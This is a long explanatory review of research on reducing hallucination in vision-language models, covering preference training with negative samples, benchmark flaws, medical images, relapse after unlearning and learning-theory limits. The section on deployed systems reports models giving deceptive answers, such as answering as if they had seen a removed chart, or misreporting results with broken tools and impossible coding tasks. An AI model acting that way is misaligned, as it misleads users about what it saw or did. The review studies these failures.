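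CP-Bench, an older benchmark, has 750 questions with true assumptions and 750 with false ones, so it also measures how often models wrongly reject true assumptions. After training, both models did so about a quarter of the time. Their overall accuracy still rose, from 50% to 73% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 54% to 69% for Qwen2-VL.

Training did not make Qwen2-VL better at recognising absent objects when asked directly. It already identified most of them as absent, and training taught it to do so even when a question implied they were present. This helps users but is not an improvement in perception. The model's scores may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same model to help decide which objects were absent.

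Hallucination also fell on real photographs, even though every training image came from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. The results don't include coverage, so some of the fall in CHAIR-S may come from captions that mention less. Scores hardly changed on HallusionBench, which includes charts and illusions. The total of its three accuracies (maximum 300) rose from 81.4 to 82.0 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 151.2 to 152.8 for Qwen2-VL.

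### Which samples help with other kinds of question

To find out what each kind of pair contributes, the researchers removed one kind at a time while keeping the total at 20,000. Removing a kind mostly hurt performance on questions of the same form, but removing the attribute pairs lowered scores on every benchmark. This did more damage than removing the pairs with true assumptions, even though the two kinds ask the same questions and differ only in how the researchers produced the answers.

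A likely reason is that both answers in an attribute pair assume the object is present. The model can't learn to tell them apart by saying "no" more often or mentioning fewer objects, so training is more likely to make it use the image.

Another experiment supports this. The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5 on 9,000 pairs whose answers mention the same objects but differ in detail, and separately on 9,000 pairs where one answer mentions an object that the other doesn't. GPT-5-mini sorted the pairs into these two groups.

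| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Before | Answers differ in detail | Answers differ in objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to a present object | 94.9% | 88.4% | 74.7% |
| "No" to a plausible absent object | 58.5% | 74.8% | 89.0% |
| Rejects a false assumption | 5.9% | 64.0% | 81.1% |

Training on pairs about details made the model considerably better at recognising when an object is absent. Training on pairs about objects seems to have helped more with this, but the model also began to miss a quarter of the objects that were present. Averaged over present and plausible absent objects, accuracy rose from 77% before training to about 82% with either set.

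As LLaVA-1.5 was trained on more samples of the same kinds, its gains in rejecting false assumptions began to level off at around 20,000 samples. Its gains in recognising when plausible objects were absent levelled off earlier. If most samples help mainly with their own kind of question, the variety of a set matters more than its size. DreamRealm adds variety with 22 types of visual task, but users can ask about an image in many more ways.

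### New photographs and new objects

Many methods in this field train on COCO photographs and are tested on other COCO photographs. Even if no photograph appears in both sets, the style and the 80 kinds of object are the same. The photographs may also have been in a model's earlier training data, and that familiarity can mislead the model, as POPEv2's tests with covered objects showed.

In *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) measured how much this familiarity matters. They built vision-language models on three language models and tested them on COCO and on Objects365, a photo collection with labels for 365 kinds of object. The table shows accuracy on adversarial yes/no questions, where guessing gives 50%.

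| Language model | COCO photographs, COCO's 80 kinds | Objects365 photographs, the same 80 kinds | Objects365 photographs, 285 other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 75.8% | 65.6% | 58.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 81.9% | 73.7% | 66.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 81.4% | 70.8% | 64.1% |

Scores fell by 8 to 11 points when the photographs changed, and by about 7 more when the kinds of object changed too. Objects365 has more labelled objects per photograph, so its scenes may simply be harder. Even so, a low error rate on COCO doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. In short captions, 3% to 5% of the objects mentioned were absent from the photograph on COCO, compared with 12% to 16% on Objects365, though more errors can also be detected with Objects365's longer list of objects.

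Earlier work had suggested that grounding, which means training a model to connect words with places in the image, reduces hallucination. Geigle and colleagues mainly set out to test this. They added 640,000 samples that link a description to a box around the object, and 150,000 captions with a box for each object mentioned.

Grounding samples had little or no effect on hallucination in either collection. With both kinds of sample, the Vicuna model's CHAIR-I went from 3.7% to 3.6% on COCO and from 12.4% to 12.6% on Objects365. The Llama-3 model improved more on Objects365, from 14.5% to 12.5%. In one example, a model drew its box correctly around a rhinoceros but called it an elephant. Geigle and colleagues trained on a modest scale and accept that a larger run might show a benefit.

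Grounding samples are almost all positive, since one can't draw a box around something that isn't there. The result is therefore consistent with the view that models need negative samples. It also shows that a large set of accurate, detailed labels can teach a model one visual skill while barely changing how often it hallucinates.

### Problems with the yardsticks

A method can also score well because its training uses the same measure as the test. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) describes CHAIR-DPO, which trains on pairs of answers written by LLaVA-1.5. A detector lists which of COCO's 80 kinds of object are in the image. The answer with the lower CHAIR-I, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, is used as the preferred one. Dropping ties removes nearly 90% of the data and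 leaves 70,000 pairs.

The pairs therefore have the same limits as CHAIR itself, which can favour short descriptions and ignores wrong colours.

| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Before | After CHAIR-DPO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, descriptions with an absent object | 47.4% | 8.6% | 82% |
| COCO photographs, CHAIR-S | 50.6% | 14.4% | 72% |
| AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | 35.0% | 14.7% | 58% |
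| AMBER, coverage | 51.7% | 46.6% | 10% |

The first two tests use COCO photographs, but AMBER has its own photographs and labels. The gain there is smaller but still large, so the model didn't just learn COCO's peculiarities. All three tests count objects, as the training did, so Compagnoni and colleagues' hallucination results don't show whether the model also makes fewer mistakes about colours or positions.

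POPE also has many wrong labels. Neuhaus and Hein corrected them, dropped the ambiguous questions and retested 17 models. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth by average F1. Ovis2-8B had seemed to miss 210 of 1,500 objects, but with the corrected labels it missed about 64 of 1,180. Many of the supposed misses were correct answers, such as saying that a photograph of a scooter contained no motorcycle.

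Labelling errors in POPE weaken some of the evidence that training makes models overlook things. After HA-DPO, LLaVA-1.5 seemed to miss 45 more real objects on POPE's random questions. But about 140 of the 1,500 "yes" labels are wrong, so some of those objects may not have been in the images. A difference of a few dozen answers on POPE can't show whether a model has become more accurate or just more cautious.

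### Medical images

Medicine is a harder test of transfer because medical images look very different from everyday photographs, and the errors differ too. In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared nine versions of DPO on two medical models with 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. Some versions contrast two answers, some contrast two images, and some do both. Each version used 10,000 training samples, as did a comparison model that had only supervised fine-tuning.

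All nine DPO versions improved accuracy on questions about medical images, but plain fine-tuning often did as well. Plain fine-tuning raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy from 38.7% to 41.0%, while the DPO versions reached 39.0% to 42.0%. Across both models, DPO beat plain fine-tuning in only seven of 18 comparisons, which suggests that much of the benefit came from extra training on correct answers rather than from contrasting them with wrong ones.

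Results on longer answers were mixed. Training LLaVA-Med on pairs of answers in which GPT-4o's hallucinated answer was marked as the worse one raised the share of expert-written findings included in its image captions from 9.1% to 12.2%, but lowered the share included in its chest X-ray reports from 15.8% to 11.0%.

Two experts then examined 40 captions and 40 X-ray reports from each of four models and judged how badly each answer misread the image.

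| LLaVA-Med | Captions: severe / minor / none | X-ray reports: severe / minor / none |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.5% / 7.5% / 10% | 82.5% / 15% / 2.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 85% / 15% / 0% | 77.5% / 17.5% / 5% |
| DPO with GPT-4o's wrong answers | 50% / 30% / 20% | 57.5% / 35% / 5% |

Here DPO did better than plain fine-tuning, so the question-answering results understate what it can do. But four out of five captions and almost all the X-ray reports still contained some misreading of the image, and many severe errors had become minor rather than disappearing.

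Kim and colleagues then built 10,000 new samples around four common mistakes: the wrong type of scan, the wrong side or position, the wrong body part, and a location that is too vague. For example, GPT-4o might change only "right" to "left" in an answer. For versions that contrast images, the second image differed in the same respect. Accuracy rose to about 45.5%, from 42.0% for the best of the nine earlier versions.

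That is good evidence for training on samples designed around a model's actual mistakes, and it suggests that samples made for everyday objects are a poor substitute. The trained model is still far from reliable. GPT-4.1, a general model without this training, scored 58.1% on the same questions.

### A larger model and harder questions

Nearly all of these experiments use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift* (Xu, 2026) reports on a much larger one, built at Meta around the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The "distribution shift" in the title is between two stages of training. The first stage uses ordinary questions about images, and the second uses 50,000 to 120,000 preference pairs about harder problems, including spatial relations, barely legible text and false assumptions.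 The study therefore doesn't test the model on images from an unfamiliar source.

Three other models compared answers to about 839 prompts from before and after the change in training. With GPT-4o as the judge, the newer model won 32.9% of the comparisons and the older one 24.7%, with most of the rest tied. The newer model's leads with the other two judges were 7.2 and 6.2 points. So the training works on a large model, but a win doesn't necessarily mean fewer hallucinations. Xu deliberately made the preferred training answers longer and more detailed, and the judges may have favoured the detail.

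### Whether suppressed errors return

Developers often fine-tune a model again after reducing its hallucinations, for instance to adapt it to a company's documents. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the errors come back after EFUF, a 2024 "unlearning" method that makes hallucinated phrases less likely while keeping correct ones likely.

They then trained the model on a small number of the original hallucinated samples, or on about 10,000 samples from its ordinary training data. They also tested their own method, SARE, which prepares the model for later changes:

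$$\min_\theta \Big[ \lambda_1 \max_{\|\epsilon\| \leq \rho} \mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}(\theta + \epsilon) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}}(\theta) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{sent}}(\theta) \Big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}$ falls as hallucinated phrases become less likely. The other two losses preserve correct phrases and fluent answers, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance. $\epsilon$ is a small change to the model's adjustable numbers, no larger than $\rho$. At each step, SARE estimates which such change would most strongly bring the hallucinations back, and trains the model to keep them unlikely even under that change.

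| LLaVA-1.5 7B | CHAIR-S | Hallucination rate judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 49.4% | 42% |
| EFUF | 41.8% | 24% |
| EFUF, then 140 hallucinated samples | 48.9% | 29% |
| EFUF, then 10,000 ordinary samples | 48.2% | 27% |
| SARE | 34.4% | 21% |
| SARE, then 140 hallucinated samples | 34.6% | 21% |
| SARE, then 10,000 ordinary samples | 37.9% | 24% |

The 140 hallucinated samples undid 93% of EFUF's improvement on CHAIR-S, but only 28% of its improvement in human evaluation. Fang and colleagues describe the return of hallucinations as catastrophic, which fits the CHAIR-S result much better than the human evaluation. Still, both measures worsened, and ordinary fine-tuning had almost as much effect as the hallucinated samples.

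SARE held up well on LLaVA-1.5 but less well on mPLUG-Owl, where the 140 samples raised CHAIR-S from 37.3% to 45.8%. The relapse tests cover unlearning, not DPO, but a similar relapse is plausible because DPO also lowers the probability of hallucinated answers. Developers should probably measure hallucination again after any later fine-tuning.

### Deployed systems

The clearest figures from a major developer are in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and concern an extreme case, in which the image is missing. Researchers removed every chart from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. The reasoning model o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time, typically by answering as if it had seen the chart. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking, gave a deceptive answer 9% of the time.

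OpenAI had trained for this situation by removing images and other important content from users' requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. The altered requests are negative samples in a broad sense, although OpenAI used them for reinforcement learning, not DPO. This training produced, or at least accompanied, one of the largest improvements on record.

Results in the same system card suggest that such training helps much more in the situations it imitates than in others. OpenAI also trained the model on broken tools and impossible coding tasks, and deception fell from 61% to 11% in a test with broken browsing tools and from 47% to 17% in a coding test. On AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of questions that have no proper answer, the share that the model rightly declined to answer rose only from 44% to 53%.

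We can't tell how much of this came from the samples, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways and OpenAI, like most developers, describes its training data only in outline. A missing chart is also easier to notice than a missing microwave, so 9% is not an estimate of how often the model misdescribes ordinary photographs.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and several generations of models have followed it. OpenAI repeated its deception tests on one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Xu's comparisons from spring 2026 include two other newer models, GPT-5.3 Instant and Gemini 3 Flash. Shown a photograph of an insect too unclear to identify, both named a specific kind, and Gemini's answer changed from a silverfish to a seed bug when the prompt changed. Xu's own model declined to name one. Xu chose these examples as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how often such errors happen, but they show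 that widely used models were still guessing at details in 2026.

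## Is a zero rate possible in principle?

None of the trained models in these experiments stopped hallucinating, but that doesn't prove that training on labelled samples could never eliminate hallucination. In learning theory, a learner given enough true and false examples can identify exactly which statements are true, often in cases where true examples alone would never be enough. But the proofs assume an unlimited supply of correct labels and give no estimate of how many a developer would need.

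### Learning from true sentences alone

In 1967 E. Mark Gold introduced a model of learning in which a language is a set of strings. To apply it to hallucination, we can take the strings to be statements and the language to be the set of true ones. The learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is correct. It receives examples one at a time and guesses a language after each. It succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point on, even if it can't tell that it has reached that point.

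Suppose the candidate sets are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all positive whole numbers. A teacher shows the learner only members of the correct set, in any order and with repeats. After seeing the numbers 1 to 8, a cautious learner guesses {1, ..., 8}. If the correct set is all positive whole numbers, this learner never settles on the right answer, because it has to change its guess every time a larger number appears. To get that case right, a learner must at some point guess "all numbers". But if it does so after seeing 1 to 8 and the correct set is {1, ..., 8}, the teacher will only repeat those eight numbers, and none of them will contradict the guess. Every guessing rule therefore fails for at least one of the candidate sets.

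One negative example is enough to correct this mistake. If the teacher says that 9 is not in the set, {1, ..., 8} is the only candidate that fits.

Gold proved that positive and negative labels together are enough to identify the correct language in any countable collection, meaning one that can be written as a list, even an endless one. The learner guesses the first language on the list that agrees with every label so far. Each wrong language listed before the correct one disagrees with it about some string, and the teacher eventually labels that string. There are only finitely many of these wrong languages, so the learner eventually reaches the correct one and stays there.

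The kitchen photograph is similar. True sentences about it mention a woman, a cat and a refrigerator. A learner could conclude that the photograph contains everything usually found in a kitchen. No true sentence about what is in the picture would contradict this, but the sentence "There is a microwave", labelled false, would.

### Two theorems about detecting hallucination

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, applied Gold's model to detecting hallucinations in a language model. Let $K$ be the set of true statements and $G$ the set of statements the language model can produce. The language model hallucinates if $G$ contains anything outside $K$. A detector receives examples one at a time, and can check whether a particular statement belongs to $G$ or to any candidate for $K$. After each example it reports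 whether the language model hallucinates, and it succeeds if its reports are correct from some point on.

Their first theorem shows that a detector trained only on true examples exists for a collection of languages if and only if a learner could identify the correct language from such examples. This identification is impossible for most collections of interest, so detection is too.

Suppose first that a learner can identify the language. The detector runs the learner and compares the model with the learner's current guess, each time checking further down a list of all possible statements. Once the guess is correct, the detector will eventually reach any false statement the model can produce.

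Now suppose that a detector exists. The learner discards every candidate language that lacks one of the true examples. Eventually, the only wrong candidates left are those that contain every true statement and some false ones. To remove these, the learner runs the detector on each candidate as if it were a model's output, and the detector eventually flags a candidate with false statements as hallucinating. The learner guesses the first candidate that passes both tests, and after enough examples this is the correct one.

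The second theorem is that detection is possible for every countable collection if the detector receives every possible statement with a correct label. In the proof, the detector checks whether the model can produce each statement labelled "false". If the model can produce one, the detector reports hallucination from then on. Every false statement arrives eventually, so the detector will catch any model that can produce one, and it never reports a model that can't.

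Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training with expert feedback. But the detector in the second proof never learns a general rule for telling true statements from false ones. It reports that the model doesn't hallucinate until someone labels one of the model's possible errors. Its report also covers the model as a whole, so it wouldn't help decide whether a new caption is correct. For most language models, the eventual report is already known, because a model that gives every string some probability must hallucinate some of the time, as Kalai and Vempala note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

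(One example in Karbasi and colleagues' paper is mistaken, although the theorems don't depend on it. The candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, and so on, and the paper says that no detector can succeed from true examples alone. In fact a learner can identify the correct set by guessing the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen.)

### Avoiding errors and covering everything

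Producing true statements can be easier than identifying all of them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that, for any countable collection of infinite languages, an algorithm can learn from true examples and, after some point, produce only new, correct strings. However, these strings may come from only a tiny part of the language.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether an algorithm could avoid errors and also have breadth, meaning that it can produce every true string it hasn't already seen. They proved that no algorithm that writes one token at a time, as language models do, can do both from true examples if the collection of languages isn't identifiable from them. If one could, a learner could check every possible string to see whether the algorithm can produce it. These checks would label every string true or false, and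 Gold's learner could use the labels to identify the correct language, which contradicts the assumption that the collection isn't identifiable.

With negative examples, the conflict disappears for every countable collection, because the learner can identify the language and then generate from all of it. Kalavasis and colleagues also showed that the probability of failure after $n$ random labelled examples can fall exponentially:

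$$P(\text{failure}) \leq C e^{-cn}$$

The bound may not fall quickly in practice, because $C$ and $c$ depend on the unknown distribution of the examples. If $C$ is 1 and $c$ is 0.01, a thousand examples bring the bound down to 0.005%. If $c$ is one billionth, reaching the same bound takes ten billion examples. A developer can't tell from the theorem which case applies.

Full breadth is also a much stricter requirement than coverage on AMBER, where a description can be useful without mentioning everything. If partial breadth is enough, a later algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei can learn from true examples to cover at least half of the correct language with only finitely many errors, provided that the examples eventually include every true string. Half is the best possible guarantee because repeated examples don't count towards the algorithm's coverage.

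The guarantee gets weaker when the examples leave out much of the language. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) showed in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* that an algorithm can cover more of the language in this case if it may keep making errors at a rate that tends to zero. If the examples only ever include a tenth of the true strings, this raises the guaranteed coverage from 5%, the previous best, to 90%. Occasional guesses let the algorithm reach true strings that it could not safely infer from the examples.

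For some collections of languages, an algorithm can make its hallucination rate tend to zero but can't stop making errors altogether. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which the strings are arranged on a branching tree, with one string at the first level of each path, two at the second, three at the third and so on. The correct language consists of all the strings along one endless path. Once the algorithm has seen one string at a branching point, it can safely produce the others there. But after all of those strings have appeared as examples, it has to guess which branch comes next, and an adversary can always make that guess wrong.

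This causes one error per level, so the algorithm never stops making errors, but its error rate keeps falling. The rate is 2% after 100 levels (100 errors in 5,050 attempts) and 0.2% after 1,000 levels (1,000 errors in 500,500 attempts).

Panigrahi and colleagues also found that for any error rate above zero, there is a collection for which an algorithm can achieve that rate but no lower one. For another collection, an adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string. These results don't establish a minimum error rate for real models, because they concern learning without negative examples and uncountable collections, which are too large to write as a list. For countable collections, Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that an algorithm can eventually stop making errors.

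### How much of this applies to images

The theorems treat each statement as true or false on its own, but whether "There is a microwave" is true depends on the photograph. One way around this is to treat each pair of a photograph and a statement as a single string. Kalavasis and colleagues say most of their results extend to models that respond to prompts, and an image could be part of the prompt.

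There are finitely many possible digital images of a fixed size, so they meet the requirement of a countable collection. But at LLaVA-1.5's input size of 336 by 336 pixels, with the usual 256 levels for each of three colours, the number of possible images has more than 815,000 digits, so labels for every image and statement will never exist. Training on a real dataset works only if the model can generalise from a tiny fraction of the possible cases, and the second detection theorem does not address whether it will.

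The labels also have to be correct. If someone labels a true statement false and the model can produce that statement, the detector in the second proof will report hallucination forever, even if the model never makes an error. Real datasets such as LRV-Instruction contain wrong answers. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection is still possible with noisy negative examples, and how many negative examples detection requires.

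A further assumption is that the learner can represent the correct answer. Gold's learner can use any amount of computation and receives each string exactly, but a vision-language model can lose visual detail before the image reaches its language model.

The theorems support one part of the optimistic view, that negative examples contain information that positive ones lack. Jiang and colleagues' experiment with altered captions also suggested this. But the theorems don't support the stronger claim that any particular number of samples would remove hallucination from a given model.

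Some researchers have also argued from computability theory that hallucination is inevitable. Suppose we number all possible models and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to each question as something the model with the same number doesn't say. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that errors can't be eliminated over infinitely many inputs, but proves that suitable training data and a suitable algorithm can make their probability negligible. The proof holds whether or not anyone could realistically prepare that data. Even so, the paper seems right about what matters in practice, since an error on one contrived question in an infinite list would make no difference to users.

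### Why models guess

A statistical argument gives a more practical reason to expect errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare producing a true answer with the simpler task of judging whether a given answer is valid. The test for the simpler task contains equal numbers of valid answers, drawn from the training distribution, and errors, drawn at random from all plausible errors. Any language model can take this test if we count an answer as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If $V$ is the number of valid answers and $E$ the number of plausible errors, the threshold is $1/E$, and

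$$\text{error rate} \geq 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

The error rate is how often the model produces a wrong answer. The miscalibration term $\delta$ is the difference between how often the model produces answers above the threshold and how often such answers occur in the training distribution.

The bound comes from adding up two kinds of misclassification. The first is an error above the threshold, which the model must sometimes produce because it gives that error a probability of more than $1/E$. The second is a valid answer below the threshold. A well-calibrated model must produce answers below the threshold about as often as they occur in the training distribution. Valid answers below the threshold can account for a total probability of at most $V/E$, so the rest must be errors.

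A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the correct date and "I don't know". If a well-calibrated model misclassifies 20% of the test answers, it must give a wrong date at least 39% of the time.

Birthdays are hard because they follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a stranger's birthday unless it has seen the date. Kalai and Vempala showed earlier that the share of such facts appearing only once in the training data is roughly a lower bound on the hallucination rate for them. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a well-calibrated model should get at least about 20% wrong. This is because the share of facts seen only once is a good estimate of how often the model will be asked about facts it has never seen.

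This bound applies to base models, which have had only their initial training. That training rewards calibration, which later training can change. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests give developers a reason to keep models guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of grading. POPE's questions about images have the same problem because they allow only "yes" or "no" as answers.

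Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above $t$. A target of 90% means a penalty of nine points, following the same arithmetic as SCAPO's reward for naming objects. To score well under this rule, the model needs a good estimate of its own chance of being right.

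### When the answer is in the picture

A model that is allowed to decline questions can avoid errors altogether. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does simple arithmetic, and otherwise says "I don't know". They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A visual version could also avoid errors, but it would decline nearly every question people ask about photographs.

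The argument about birthdays doesn't apply directly to images. A model may never have seen a particular kitchen, but if a microwave is clearly visible, the photograph contains the answer. The bound based on rare facts therefore gives no reason to expect a minimum error rate for such questions. It may still apply when the answer depends on outside knowledge, such as the name of a rare tool or of the person holding it.

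Counting letters is a closer comparison, because the answer is also in the input. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly found one. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to the models rather than the training data, which was probably similar. Counting letters is difficult partly because a language model receives words in chunks such as "SEE" instead of single letters. A vision encoder similarly turns a patch of an image into numbers from which small details are hard to recover.

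For questions with exactly one correct answer among at least $m$ choices, and no option to decline, their theory gives the bound

$$\text{error rate} \geq 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right) \times \text{opt}$$

where opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any setting of the model's adjustable numbers could achieve. We can apply this to the oven clock that LLaVA-1.5's input size makes unreadable. Suppose that photographs taken at 3:05 and 8:05 look identical to the model and are equally common, and that the model must choose between the two times. Any rule that accepts "3:05" for one photograph accepts it for the other, so opt is 1/2. With $m = 2$ the error rate is at least 1/2, however many labelled samples the model has trained on.

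A model that is allowed to decline to answer never has to be wrong about this clock, but declining would be a failure if the clock were large and clear. Blurred or partly hidden objects fall between these cases, and the model has to estimate how reliable its reading of them is.

A model that answers whenever it is reasonably sure would still hallucinate sometimes, even if its confidence is accurate. If it makes a claim only when it is at least 99% confident, up to 1% of its claims can still be wrong.

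### How rare errors add up

A detailed description may contain twenty claims. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, about 18% of such descriptions will contain at least one error ($1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$).

To reduce that share to 1%, the rate per claim would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one error in 2,000 claims. These figures assume that errors are independent, which is a simplification because one invented object often leads to another. If errors always came in pairs, a 1% rate per claim would put errors in about 10% of descriptions instead of 18%, but each faulty description would contain at least two.

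Testing for such low rates takes many trials. If a model's true error rate is 1%, the chance that it makes no errors in 300 independent trials is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. So 300 error-free trials show only that the rate is probably below 1%. More generally, by the $3/n$ rule, $n$ error-free trials show that the rate is probably below $3/n$. Showing that it is below 0.05% would therefore take about 6,000 error-free trials, and below one in a million about three million. Twenty claims about one photograph don't count as twenty independent trials, since a blurred or unusual photograph can cause several errors at once. And if a judge wrongly rejects one correct claim in a thousand, even a model that never hallucinates will appear to make about 6 errors in 6,000 trials.
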